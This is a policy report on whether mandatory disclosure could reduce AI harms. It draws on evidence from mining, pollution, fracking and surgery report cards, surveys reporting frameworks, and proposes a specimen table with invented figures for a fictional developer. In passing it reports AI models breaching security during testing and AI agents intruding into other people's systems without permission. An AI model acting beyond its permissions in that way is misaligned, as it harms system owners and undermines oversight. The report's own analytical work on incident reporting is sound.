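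The number of entries also doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because an entry has no fixed size. The suicide incident concerns one session, while another entry covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualization of minors. The 3 million images that Grok may have made could fill one entry or several, depending on how editors divide up the news.

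Automated summaries also introduce errors. According to the AI-written summary in the OECD's entry *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, SpaceX disclosed that Grok had generated sexual images of minors. SpaceX actually disclosed that others had alleged this. The entry lists children and businesses as the affected groups but omits women, who were the subjects of most of the images. A researcher who used these labels to count harm to women would miss one of the largest cases on record. Entry dates can also mislead. The OECD's September entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers events between April and July.

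A researcher could estimate the total number of incidents from two databases with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Ecologists catch animals twice and count how many are caught both times. If one database lists 200 incidents, the other lists 150, and 100 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 100, or 300. The method works only if appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Both databases draw on the news, so a famous case will be in both. The estimate of 300 would therefore cover roughly only the incidents that reach the press.

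Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of conversations, images or tasks, which usually only the developers have. The Grok estimates are a rare exception because Grok posted in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could therefore draw a random sample from everything the account had produced and estimate what share was sexual. It could not have done this from any number of press reports, or for the images that people make in Grok's private app.

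## Whether mandatory disclosure has reduced harm in other industries

Outsiders uncovered most of the AI harms that became public, sometimes years after they occurred. A law could make developers report such harms, but reporting wouldn't necessarily reduce them. California's frontier AI law has applied only since January 2026, so the best evidence comes from older rules in other industries. US disclosure rules cut serious injuries in mines and salt pollution near fracking wells by roughly a tenth, compared with places the rules didn't cover. But publishing death rates for heart surgery left sicker patients worse off.

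Injuries may already have been falling before a disclosure rule took effect, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Most of these studies therefore compare the change at companies that had to report with the change at similar companies that didn't. If injuries fell by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 12 percentage points. The method works only if injuries in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the rule.

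### Mine safety records repeated to investors

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about finance. Companies registered with the SEC must list their mines' serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issues an order over an imminent danger, the company must also file a notice within four business days. Companies must report this information even when it is not financially material.

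The federal mine safety agency had published the same records on its website since 2000, so none of this information was new. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used this overlap to isolate the effect of bringing information to more readers. A disclosure rule usually does that and releases new facts at the same time. Here the facts were already public, so any improvement had to come from who saw them and how easily. The website listed mines one by one, often under a subsidiary's name, and had few visitors. The financial reports grouped the records by parent company and put them in front of investors, analysts and journalists.

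Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other US mines from 2002 to 2013. At the mines covered by the disclosure rule, safety citations per inspection hour fell by 11% relative to the others. Injuries that killed workers, permanently disabled them or kept them off work for at least a week fell by 13%. These mines averaged 1.45 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so the rule prevented about two a year per 1,000 workers.

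The improvement came with a 7.1% drop in coal output per hour of work, which the researchers estimated would add labor costs equal to about 0.9% of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* gives 0.9% as the drop in productivity, which makes the drop look much smaller.

Investors seem to have contributed to the change. Before the rule, share prices did not measurably move when the agency posted an imminent danger order on its website. Once companies also had to file a notice of the order, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. The evidence on share prices is weaker than the evidence on injuries, because only about a quarter of the companies ever filed a notice and the average fall is only just distinguishable from ordinary price movements.

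The main doubt is that public anger over the disaster that led to the rule might have made listed companies more careful even without a reporting requirement. Christensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern after a fatal accident in 2006, which led to a law covering every mine, and found that listed companies' mines and other mines responded alike. Another doubt is that inspectors may have gone easier on companies once serious citations had to appear in financial reports, but minor citations, which companies didn't have to report, also fell.

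It is harder to tell which readers' attention made the difference. Executives must certify their companies' financial reports, so some may have paid attention to the safety records in them for the first time. The rule also added to a strict system of inspections and fines, with fines totaling more than $150 million in 2011. The study therefore can't show what publicity would do in an industry without inspectors.

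### Toxic releases and self-reported figures

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known US disclosure rule on pollution. Since 1987, it has required manufacturing plants to report how much of a listed chemical they release if they have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set amount of that chemical. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005). They were still falling in 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

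Early research attributed much of the reduction in emissions to pressure from investors. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the emissions data came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. A fall in the share price would give executives a reason to cut emissions.

Bui doubts that disclosure caused most of the decline. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers can't compare releases before and after the rule. The share price studies treated each company as separate evidence, although all the figures came out on the same day. If oil shares fell that day because of news about oil prices, 50 falling shares would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant reaction in oil companies' share prices.

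Bui also found that refineries' toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the law already limited. Refineries in states with their own targets for reducing toxic releases were cleaner than those elsewhere. Bui concludes that disclosure probably helped mainly because state and local governments used the data to regulate. A similar study of other industries might find that disclosure itself did more, since refineries face unusually heavy regulation.

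The reported decline may also be larger than the real one. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reports with EPA air monitor readings and found that large reported drops did not always match them. Plants often estimate their releases, so a change in estimation method can lower the reported total without reducing pollution.

### Fracking and local pressure

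Fracking releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock deep underground. A 2005 federal law confirmed that companies didn't have to disclose the chemicals. Between 2010 and 2015, states began requiring companies to publish each new well's location, operator and chemicals, with exceptions for trade secrets.

*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) avoided the problem of self-reported data by using public water monitors' readings of four salts that are highly concentrated in fracking wastewater. The readings came from rivers and lakes in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. The paper compared watersheds that had fracking with nearby ones that didn't. After the disclosure rules took effect, salt concentrations fell by 9–14% relative to the comparison areas, although the fall for one salt, bromide, could have been due to chance. An earlier version, *Internalizing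 Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), put the range at 9–17%.

Companies mostly became more careful and drilled only slightly fewer wells. Spills became less common, and the rise in salt that usually appears three to six months after drilling begins was 22% smaller. The rules reduced this pollution even though they did not require companies to disclose what was in their wastewater, which is its main source.

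Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement in water quality to public pressure. After the disclosure rules took effect, local newspapers published more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests increased. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and where listed companies owned more of the wells.

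Public concern about fracking may have led states to adopt the rules, and could by itself have changed how companies behaved. Bonetti and colleagues tested whether public pressure, politics or economic conditions explained when each state acted, and concluded that the timing did not bias their results. Salt levels near new wells were generally well below toxic limits even before the improvement, so the study is evidence that pollution fell, but not that fewer people became ill.

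### Better figures without less harm

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Early studies found that deaths among bypass patients in New York fell sharply. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons had begun to operate on healthier people, which is another explanation for this apparent success.

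Suppose 2% of a surgeon's healthier patients die, and 10% of the sicker ones. If the surgeon operates on 50 of each, about 6 of the 100 patients die. With 90 healthier patients and 10 sicker ones, about 3 die. The death rate halves although the surgeon is no more skilled, and 40 sicker people have to find another surgeon or go without surgery. The states adjusted their figures for patients' health, but a surgeon can notice signs of risk that aren't in the state's data.

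To detect this, Dranove and colleagues followed elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Bypass surgery became more common, but only among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points. The average for all heart attack patients was about 9%. Second heart attacks also became more common. Only one of the two main versions of the analysis found a significant increase in deaths among sicker patients.

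The study covers at most the first four years of the reports, and weaker surgeons may later have improved or stopped operating. It also found that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit. Dranove and colleagues do not conclude that report cards are always harmful. They suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, so that surgeons would gain less by turning patients away.

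Companies can also shift harm to operations they don't have to report on. A US rule has required large emitters of greenhouse gases to report their emissions since 2010. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarizes Yang, Muller and Liang's study of power plants. Emissions fell by more than 7% at plants that had to report, but rose by at least 25% at some small plants that were exempt. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the owners of those exempt plants also owned plants that had to report. Yang and colleagues found no clear reduction across the companies as a whole, although the mandatory reports alone would have suggested one.

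### Modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with annual sales of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains. The Act suggests topics for the statement but doesn't require any particular measure, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but the Act sets no fine for failing to publish. An independent review in 2019 estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying.

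These weaknesses don't prove that the Act had no effect, because forced labor is hidden and nobody has a reliable count of it in companies' supply chains from before 2015. The Act's effect is very hard to study because companies don't have to report a measure of forced labor. A reader can compare a mine's injuries across two years, but usually can't tell from two years of slavery statements whether a company's suppliers have reduced their use of forced labor.

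### When disclosure changed conduct

Four conditions help explain why the mining and fracking rules changed what companies did, while the slavery statements left so little evidence that they had:

- People can count the harm, or something closely connected to it.
- The information concerns a named site or company.
- Someone who reads it can impose a cost on the company.
- Someone other than the company can check the figures.

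The mining rule meets all four conditions, since government inspectors write the citations and investors can sell their shares. Fracking disclosure meets them less fully, because monitors usually can't trace salt in a river to one operator. But the disclosures told residents who had drilled each well, and public monitors measured the water. The Toxics Release Inventory meets the first two conditions, but outside checks on it have always been weak and the public can't easily use it. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, note that the raw data take considerable expertise to interpret, so some states produced simpler reports.

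The condition that readers can punish the company is the hardest to meet when the harm falls on third parties. A study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, as summarized by the investment firm Mirova, found that companies lost an average of 0.62% of their market value when news of an environmental violation came out. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of market value, so the expected penalties were enough to explain the loss, and the researchers found no clear sign of further damage to the companies' reputations. In fraud cases, lost reputation accounted for more than 90% of what companies lost. Victims of fraud can stop doing business with the company, whereas people who breathe a factory's exhaust may never have done business with it.

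*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a *California Law Review* article, is more skeptical. It reviews several US environmental programs and argues that disclosure rules mostly fail to improve the environment. It finds that the most promising rules work through the law, and that pressure from markets and public opinion does not drive the change. This fits Bui's findings on refineries. The fracking study suggests that public pressure does matter, because the improvement was larger where there were newspapers and protests, although companies may also have feared that protests would lead to a ban.

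Meeting the four conditions doesn't guarantee that disclosure will reduce harm. The heart surgery reports arguably met all of them. Deaths are easy to count, the reports named hospitals and surgeons, patients and their doctors could choose someone else, and the states collected clinical data to adjust the figures. Providers responded to the reports, but partly by avoiding sicker patients. The conditions make an organization more likely to react to disclosure, but whether the reaction reduces harm depends on whether the organization has an easier way to improve its figures than reducing harm.

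These conditions come from a few rules that also differed in many other ways, and none of the studies tested the conditions separately. They are a reasonable guide to which AI harms disclosure might reduce, but not to the size of the reduction.

### Which AI harms meet the conditions

| Harm | Can people count it? | Named site or company? | Who could act on it? | What outside check exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
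| Data center exhaust and water use | Yes | Yes | Residents, permit authorities, courts | Air monitors, thermal cameras, water utilities' records |
| Data workers' low pay | Yes | Yes, if the developer names its contractors | Unions, labor inspectors, some investors | Payrolls and workers' testimony |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes, though consent is hard to judge | Only if a company runs the tool | Regulators, police, app stores | Samples of public posts, but not of private use |
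| AI agents' intrusions into other people's systems | Yes | Yes | The systems' owners, regulators | The owners' records, once they know where to look |
| Crises after chatbot use | Signs of distress, but rarely the harm a chatbot caused | Yes | Parents, courts, regulators | Very little, because chats are private |
| Lost jobs | In total, but not those due to one model | Rarely | Governments | Employment statistics, which don't give the cause |

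Of the harms from AI, pollution from data centers most closely resembles those that the older environmental rules covered. Equipment can measure it, it comes from a fixed place, and the people it affects live nearby. In Memphis, images from a thermal camera were enough to challenge the official account of how many turbines were running. The greenhouse gas rule points to a likely weakness. If developers had to report only on data centers they owned, Anthropic could leave out the exhaust from computing power it rents from SpaceX.

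Data workers' pay is nearly as suitable for mandatory disclosure, because a wage is a simple number and the workers know whether the reported figure is correct. But they have less power than mine investors, and many live in countries where the developer has no office and labor inspectors have few resources. Psychological injuries are harder to report than wages because they need a diagnosis.

Reports of intrusions by AI agents would share a problem with the Toxics Release Inventory, which is that outsiders could rarely check the figures. A developer that never searched its logs for intrusions would have none to report.

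Disclosure about users in crisis carries a risk like the one in heart surgery. If a law made developers publish how often their chatbots reply badly to suicidal users, a developer could improve its figure by having the chatbot end every conversation that mentioned suicide. Users would get fewer bad replies but no help, and some might turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Counting the people the chatbot turned away would reveal this tactic, just as Dranove and colleagues revealed surgeons' choices by following patients who never had an operation. The count still wouldn't show what happened to those users afterward.

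Job losses meet the fewest conditions. If a law required developers to describe their models' effects on employment, the disclosures would probably resemble modern slavery statements, because a developer can't count the jobs that its customers cut or never create.

Even for the AI harms that best fit the comparison with other industries, the older disclosure rules suggest a modest effect. The clearest reductions were about a tenth, in industries that already had inspectors or active local opponents. A disclosure rule that cut the 1.8 million sexualized images of women that Grok posted in nine days by the same proportion would have left more than 1.6 million.

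## Reporting frameworks that would cover affected groups

Several reporting frameworks cover harms that frontier AI laws leave out, such as low pay for data workers and pollution from data centers. Most are voluntary, and none specifies the figures an AI developer should publish about each affected group. The EU's sustainability reporting rules come closest to a binding duty. They may apply to OpenAI and Anthropic from the 2028 financial year, but either company could fall outside them because of how it books its European sales.

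| Framework | People it covers | Binding on a frontier developer? | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting by non-EU groups | Workers, suppliers' workers, communities, consumers | Yes, above certain sizes | An outside reviewer, less strictly than in a full audit | Draft standard; first reports due in 2029 |
| GRI standards | Anyone a company significantly affects | No | Nobody, unless the company hires a reviewer | In use |
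| Partnership on AI's recommendations | Workers, communities, people whose rights AI affects | No | Nobody | Draft for testing since July 2026 |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Anyone whose human rights a company affects | No | Nobody | Endorsed by the UN in 2011 |
| OECD due diligence guidance for AI | People, society and the environment | No | Government offices that hear complaints | Published |
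| OECD reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima code | Society in general | No | Nobody audits the answers | In use since 2025 |
| OECD common format for AI incidents | People harmed in an incident | Only if a government adopts it | The authority that adopts it | Published in 2025 |
| US bill on AI-related job losses | Employees and job seekers | Yes, as an employer | The Labor Department | Introduced in November 2025 |

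### The EU's sustainability reporting rules

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to report on their effects on people and the environment. In February 2026 the EU limited the directive to European companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees, according to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published* (2026). These companies must still apply double materiality, but under shorter standards that the Commission adopted in July.

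EFRAG is drafting a separate standard for groups based outside the EU. It uses impact materiality alone, according to EY's *EFRAG consults on sustainability reporting standards for non-EU groups* (2026). A developer therefore couldn't omit a harm just because it was too small to matter to investors.

According to National Law Review's *Next Steps for Non-EU Groups in Scope of the CSRD* (2026), the directive covers a non-EU group if its EU turnover exceeded €450 million in each of the previous two financial years and it has an EU subsidiary with turnover above €200 million. If it has no such subsidiary, an EU branch with turnover above €200 million counts instead.

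OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly sell enough in the EU to meet the €450 million threshold, which is $540 million at $1.20 to the euro. That is about 4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports as $13.07 billion. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if its sales did not grow in the second half, Anthropic would meet the threshold with less than 2% of the year's total coming from the EU. About a third of its sales came from outside the United States in 2025.

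The €200 million test for a subsidiary is less certain, because the result depends on how the subsidiary records its revenue. The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland* reports that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the direct provider of its services to EU users in February 2024. But OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for that year describe the company as an agent, which records revenue from customers on a net basis, counting only the share it keeps. If it collected €1 billion from European customers and passed €960 million to its parent, its turnover from those customers would be €40 million, far below the threshold. The subsidiary also charges its parent for services, which would add to its turnover. It filed its 2024 accounts under the rules for small companies, but its business may have grown enough since then to pass the test.

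Anthropic has subsidiaries in the EU too, but it made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which collect customers' payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Some European sales may therefore never appear in its European subsidiaries' accounts. Google and Meta could not avoid coverage this way, because their Irish subsidiaries each book tens of billions of euros in sales a year.

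The draft would also let a non-EU group limit most of its report to "EU-related impacts", meaning effects of its activities in the EU and effects linked to products or services it sells or provides there. Only climate impacts would always need global coverage. Workers in Kenya who label data for a chatbot sold in France would still count, judging by a similar example in National Law Review of a supplier outside the EU. It is unclear whether the Turkish news outlets that lost traffic from Google would count, because the harm happened outside the EU and Google's provision of search in the EU may not be enough of a link.

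Frontier developers may not be able to use the option. According to Slaughter and May's *CSRD update*, a group must be able to identify its EU-related impacts meaningfully, for example because it has a separate business segment for the EU or products designed for that market. A developer that trains one model and sells it worldwide would struggle to identify which part of the training data or exhaust emissions relates to the EU.

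The option may also disappear. EFRAG included it only because the Commission asked, according to Jones Day's *CSRD for Non-EU Groups* (2026). EFRAG also asked in its consultation whether companies should report human rights impacts globally. Such a requirement would remove any doubt about whether data workers are covered. On December 3, Business Quarter's *Europe reconsiders overseas sustainability reporting requirements* (2026) reported that EFRAG's board had not decided whether to keep the option. EFRAG's advice is due in January 2027.

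Even a developer fully in scope would have a lot of discretion in its disclosures. Partnership on AI notes that no European standard is about AI, so a company must write its own disclosures where the existing topics don't cover a material impact. The standards already cover pollution and suppliers' workers. Harm to a woman shown in a fake sexual image fits less easily, because she is neither a customer nor part of a community near the company's operations.

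Outside reviewers will provide only "limited assurance", and the EU has dropped the option of requiring more later, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). In limited assurance, a reviewer typically states that it found nothing to suggest the report is materially wrong, which takes much less testing than stating that the report is right. Arthur Cox describes a cap on what companies can ask of businesses with fewer than 1,000 employees in their supply chain. That could make it harder to get pay records from a small labeling contractor.

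### GRI and Partnership on AI

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes the best-known voluntary standards for reporting impacts on the economy, the environment and people, including their human rights. The standards use impact materiality, which means that a company chooses what to report by how significant its impacts are. GRI has standards on subjects such as water and emissions, so a developer could report its data centers' water use in a form that readers can compare with a factory's. But it has no standard on AI, so the developer would have to choose its own measures of harm to chatbot users. GRI recommends outside assurance but doesn't require it.

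Partnership on AI's draft is meant to fill that gap without creating another standard. It lists subjects for companies to consider when they report under GRI, the European rules or investor-focused standards. Several concern affected groups directly:

- effects on the number and quality of jobs
- effects on human rights, especially for people at heightened risk of becoming vulnerable
- energy, water and effects on communities
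- complaint channels and remedies for people a company has harmed
- which groups the company consulted, what they told it, and how that changed its strategy

The draft also includes a question about the percentage of revenue that comes from high-risk uses, which include mental health advice and companionship. The answer would help outsiders judge whether a developer profits from the conversations where its safeguards matter most.

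Partnership on AI does not define the measures in its draft, so two developers could both report on "job quality" without giving any comparable information. It advises companies to disregard any requirement that would produce immaterial information, and warns that many of AI's effects are not suited to numerical measures. That warning is reasonable for lost jobs but not for wages or water. *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, Partnership on AI's announcement of the draft, presents it mainly as help for investors, with benefits for others. Partnership on AI is asking companies to test the draft, and no company is required to use it.

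### Human rights due diligence and the OECD's frameworks

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights start with the people affected. Under the principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm to people's rights, acting on it, tracking the results and explaining publicly how they deal with it. They should report formally where the risk of severe harm is high.

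A company's responsibilities depend on its connection to the harm. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help remedy it. If a business partner causes the harm and the company's products or services are directly linked to it, the company should use its influence over the partner. This distinction matters to the argument that contractors are responsible for data workers' pay. A developer that negotiates a price too low to cover a decent wage has arguably contributed to the low pay, even if a contractor employs the workers. A developer whose open model is used in someone else's "nudification" app may only be linked to the harm, though it could have contributed if it ignored obvious warnings.

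The OECD uses a similar approach in its due diligence guidance for AI. The guidance is voluntary, but it is linked to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that follow those guidelines must run an office, called a National Contact Point, that hears complaints about companies. A union could complain there about a developer's treatment of data workers. The office can offer mediation and publish a statement on the case, but it can't order the company to pay anyone or to release its records.

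The EU has turned part of this approach into law. According to Arthur Cox, its due diligence directive will cover non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover, and member states have until July 2028 to write it into national law. The threshold does not depend on a subsidiary, so the way OpenAI books its Irish revenue would not take it out of scope. At $1.20 to the euro, €1.5 billion is about 14% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

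The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. Developers answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the first to take part, in April 2025. The questions are mostly about procedures, so a developer could describe in detail how it handles reports of sexual images without stating how many reports it received.

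Another OECD document, a common format for reporting AI incidents, has 29 criteria, including the type of harm, its severity and who was affected. It is better suited to third-party harm than California's form, which has no question about who was hurt. But the format doesn't oblige anyone to use it. It would be most useful if several governments adopted it, because researchers could then add up reports from different countries without guessing whether the categories matched.

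### Bills on reporting job losses

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require employers, not AI developers, to report how AI affects jobs. Large companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained because of it, and how many positions they had left empty. The department would publish the results. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

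The bill rightly puts the reporting duty on the company that cut the job, so Anthropic would have to report on its own staff but not on the staff of a bank that uses Claude. The bill would also cover unfilled vacancies, which mass layoff notices miss.

Its weakness is that employers would decide what counts as "because of AI". A company that replaces 50 of 200 support agents with a chatbot during a fall in sales could truthfully attribute the job cuts to either. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on their notices of mass layoffs if automation contributed. In early filings, no employer ticked it. The form gives no way to tell whether AI caused none of those layoffs or employers preferred not to report it.

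### A specimen disclosure table

No framework supplies a set of figures for all the main affected groups. The table below shows one possible set for Larkfield, a fictional developer that sells a chatbot with an image tool, offers AI agents to businesses and rents some of its computing power. Each row has a denominator so readers can calculate a rate.

| Affected group | Indicator | Unit | Denominator | Data source | Outside verifier | May be withheld |
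|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers | Workers paid below a local living wage, by country | People | Everyone who labeled, rated or moderated data for Larkfield that year, including through contractors | Contractors' payrolls | A labor auditor who interviews workers without managers present | Workers' names, contractors' prices |
| People who lose work | Whole tasks that business customers hand to the model, by occupation | Tasks | All tasks from business customers | Classified usage records | A national statistics agency | Customers' names |
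| Users in crisis and their families | Replies that fall short of clinical standards | Replies | All replies to users who express suicidal plans or intent | A random sample of conversations | Independent clinicians bound by confidentiality | All message text, details of how detection works |
| People in fake sexual images | People whose complaints Larkfield has confirmed | People | Million images generated | Complaint records | A hotline or online safety regulator | Images, prompts, complainants' names |
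| Residents near data centers | Nitrogen oxides from on-site generators, for each owned or rented site | Tons a year | Megawatt-hours the site used | Monitors in the exhaust stacks | The local air pollution authority | Security details of the site |
| Owners of systems that agents enter | Actions on outside systems without permission | Incidents | Million agent tasks with internet access | Agents' activity records | A security firm that searches a sample of the records again | Owners' names if they ask, and flaws until someone fixes them |

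Only the row on lost work has no measure of harm. It shows where the model is taking over tasks, and a statistics agency would have to compare that with employment in each occupation to measure the harm. The row on images counts people instead of pictures, but it leaves out anyone who never learns that an image exists.

Two completed rows might look like this. **All the numbers are invented.**

| | Data workers | Users in crisis |
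|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 8,400 workers | 2 million replies |
| Method | Full payroll count | Clinicians rated a random sample of 2,000 replies |
| Result | 1,260 paid below a living wage | 60 in the sample fell short |
| Rate | 15% | 3% |
| Detail | Kenya: 900 of 3,000; Philippines: 360 of 3,600; United States: 0 of 1,800 | Estimated total: 60,000 replies, with a likely range of 45,000 to 75,000 |
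| Verifier's finding | Pay matched the payroll for 184 of 200 workers interviewed | Two clinicians disagreed on 18% of replies, and a third decided |
| Withheld | Names of workers, prices of two contractors | All message text |

A union in Nairobi could use the first column in pay negotiations and ask about the 16 workers whose pay did not match. A parent could learn from the second column that the chatbot usually responds acceptably but fails tens of thousands of times a year. The column would not show whether any of those failures led to a death. The range accounts only for sampling error, so it is too narrow if the detector misses many users in crisis.

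### The case for keeping reports narrow

The best argument against such a table is that a reporting system has limited capacity and its most important task is to catch a disaster early. Kolt and colleagues note that public databases already collect tangible harms from AI but largely miss near misses, newly discovered dangerous capabilities and risks that have not yet caused damage. Developers hold most of that information. Outsiders can photograph a gas turbine, for example, but they can't see that a model in testing has become able to help make a pathogen. A government that doesn't receive this information from developers may have no other warning.

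Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that a broad definition can cause important reports to be missed. For example, if an office can examine 1,000 reports a year and receives only that many, it can read all 20 that concern urgent dangers. If a wider law raises the total to 5,000 and the office picks at random, it will examine only four of those 20 on average. Sorting the reports by severity would help, but early reports are often too incomplete to sort well. Companies also interpret vague terms differently, so nobody can compare their reports.

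The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information with one another about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum credits this narrow scope with getting the right specialists involved, and reports that the exchange has led members to improve their safety and security. It argues that companies will share less if a candid warning to a rival could expose them to a penalty or a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that a developer has a reason not to run a test if it must disclose every bad result.

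These are good reasons to keep urgent incident reports and confidential exchanges narrow, but they apply much less to yearly totals, such as California's counts of crisis referrals. The Forum distinguishes ongoing information sharing, formal notice of an incident, and emergency response. Larkfield's table fits none of these categories and would be received separately from a warning about a pathogen. Even Kolt and colleagues would have developers report injuries and environmental harm, though not to the public.

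Wider reporting could still draw attention away from catastrophic risk inside a company. For most rows of the table, few of the same staff would be involved, since payroll records come from contractors and emissions data from the engineers who run the sites. But the security specialists who would search the records for intrusions by AI agents also investigate the most dangerous behavior. Lawmakers' attention is also limited. A bill that covered wages, emissions and pandemics would have more opponents than a bill on pandemics alone, so adding the table's requirements to a catastrophic risk law could defeat both. Separate laws would avoid that, and California already requires reports on suicide referrals and reports on catastrophic risk under different laws, with different offices responsible for them.

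### Other objections and the replies to them

Liability is the hardest objection to answer fully. If Larkfield publishes that 3% of its replies to suicidal users were inadequate, lawyers for bereaved families will quote the figure, but they will have no such figure to use against a rival that never measured its own rate. Requiring all large developers to measure the rate would remove the rival's advantage and address Kolt and colleagues' concern that no company wants to go first. They also suggest a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability for taking part in the reporting system.

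A narrow safe harbor could stop a court from treating the published rate as an admission of fault while leaving the conversations themselves available as evidence. If the protection were broader, it could prevent a family from using anything the company had included in a report, so the company's disclosures would weaken the claims of the people harmed. The narrow rule would still leave developers with some reason to avoid looking for problems, which is why the table needs a fixed sample and an outside verifier.

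Users' privacy is a serious concern for the row on crises but hardly matters for the rows on wages and exhaust. Even if a company publishes only totals, they can sometimes reveal private information about individuals. If Larkfield reported 41 users in crisis in a county, and 40 in the same county without one village, readers would know that one person in the village was suicidal. A rule against publishing counts for small groups, or figures that let readers calculate those counts, would prevent this. Clinicians would still have to read some very private conversations. Removing names and places first would reduce the intrusion, and a law could let users refuse, although the sample would then be less representative.

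Companies could also game the figures. If Larkfield moved 1,000 jobs from Kenya to the Philippines, its rate of underpaid workers would fall from 15% to 12.6%, even if the rate in each country stayed the same. The row therefore lists each country separately. A falling rate can also hide growing harm. If Larkfield cut its emissions per megawatt-hour by 40% but doubled its electricity use, its total emissions would rise by 20%, so residents need the total as well as the rate. For users in crisis, the table would also need a count of the conversations that the chatbot ended. Paired figures make gaming harder, but a company can usually find a weakness that the designers did not foresee.

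Cost was the EU's main reason for cutting back its reporting rules. The revised European standards should reduce reporting costs by more than 30% per company, according to Mayer Brown's *European Commission adopts revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). Larkfield's table is much shorter than those standards, and even its most delicate row need not be expensive to complete. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on 2,000 replies, at $200 an hour, their time would cost about $67,000. That is roughly 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, the level at which California's extra duties begin. Audits of contractors in several countries would cost more. The same duties would be unreasonable for a university that releases a small model, so the table should apply only to large developers.

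Some harms can't be traced to a single developer. A translator may lose work because her clients use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and because demand has fallen. No single company's disclosure could show how much of that loss each developer caused. But the developers could each report, in the same categories, how much translation their business customers do with their models, and a statistics agency could compare employment at firms that use AI heavily with employment at similar firms that don't. The results would help a government decide whether to pay for retraining, but they wouldn't help the translator prove that a particular company owes her money, and it would be a mistake to present them as if they could.

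### How affected groups would take part

Larkfield's table reflects someone's judgment about which harms matter, and people in the affected groups may disagree. Data workers might care more about how many hours they spend on violent material than about the living wage, and residents might prefer a measure of noise. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should consult people they may harm. Under Partnership on AI's draft, a company would name the groups it consulted, report what they told it and explain what it changed as a result. The explanation of changes is the most useful of these, because a company can hold many meetings without changing anything.

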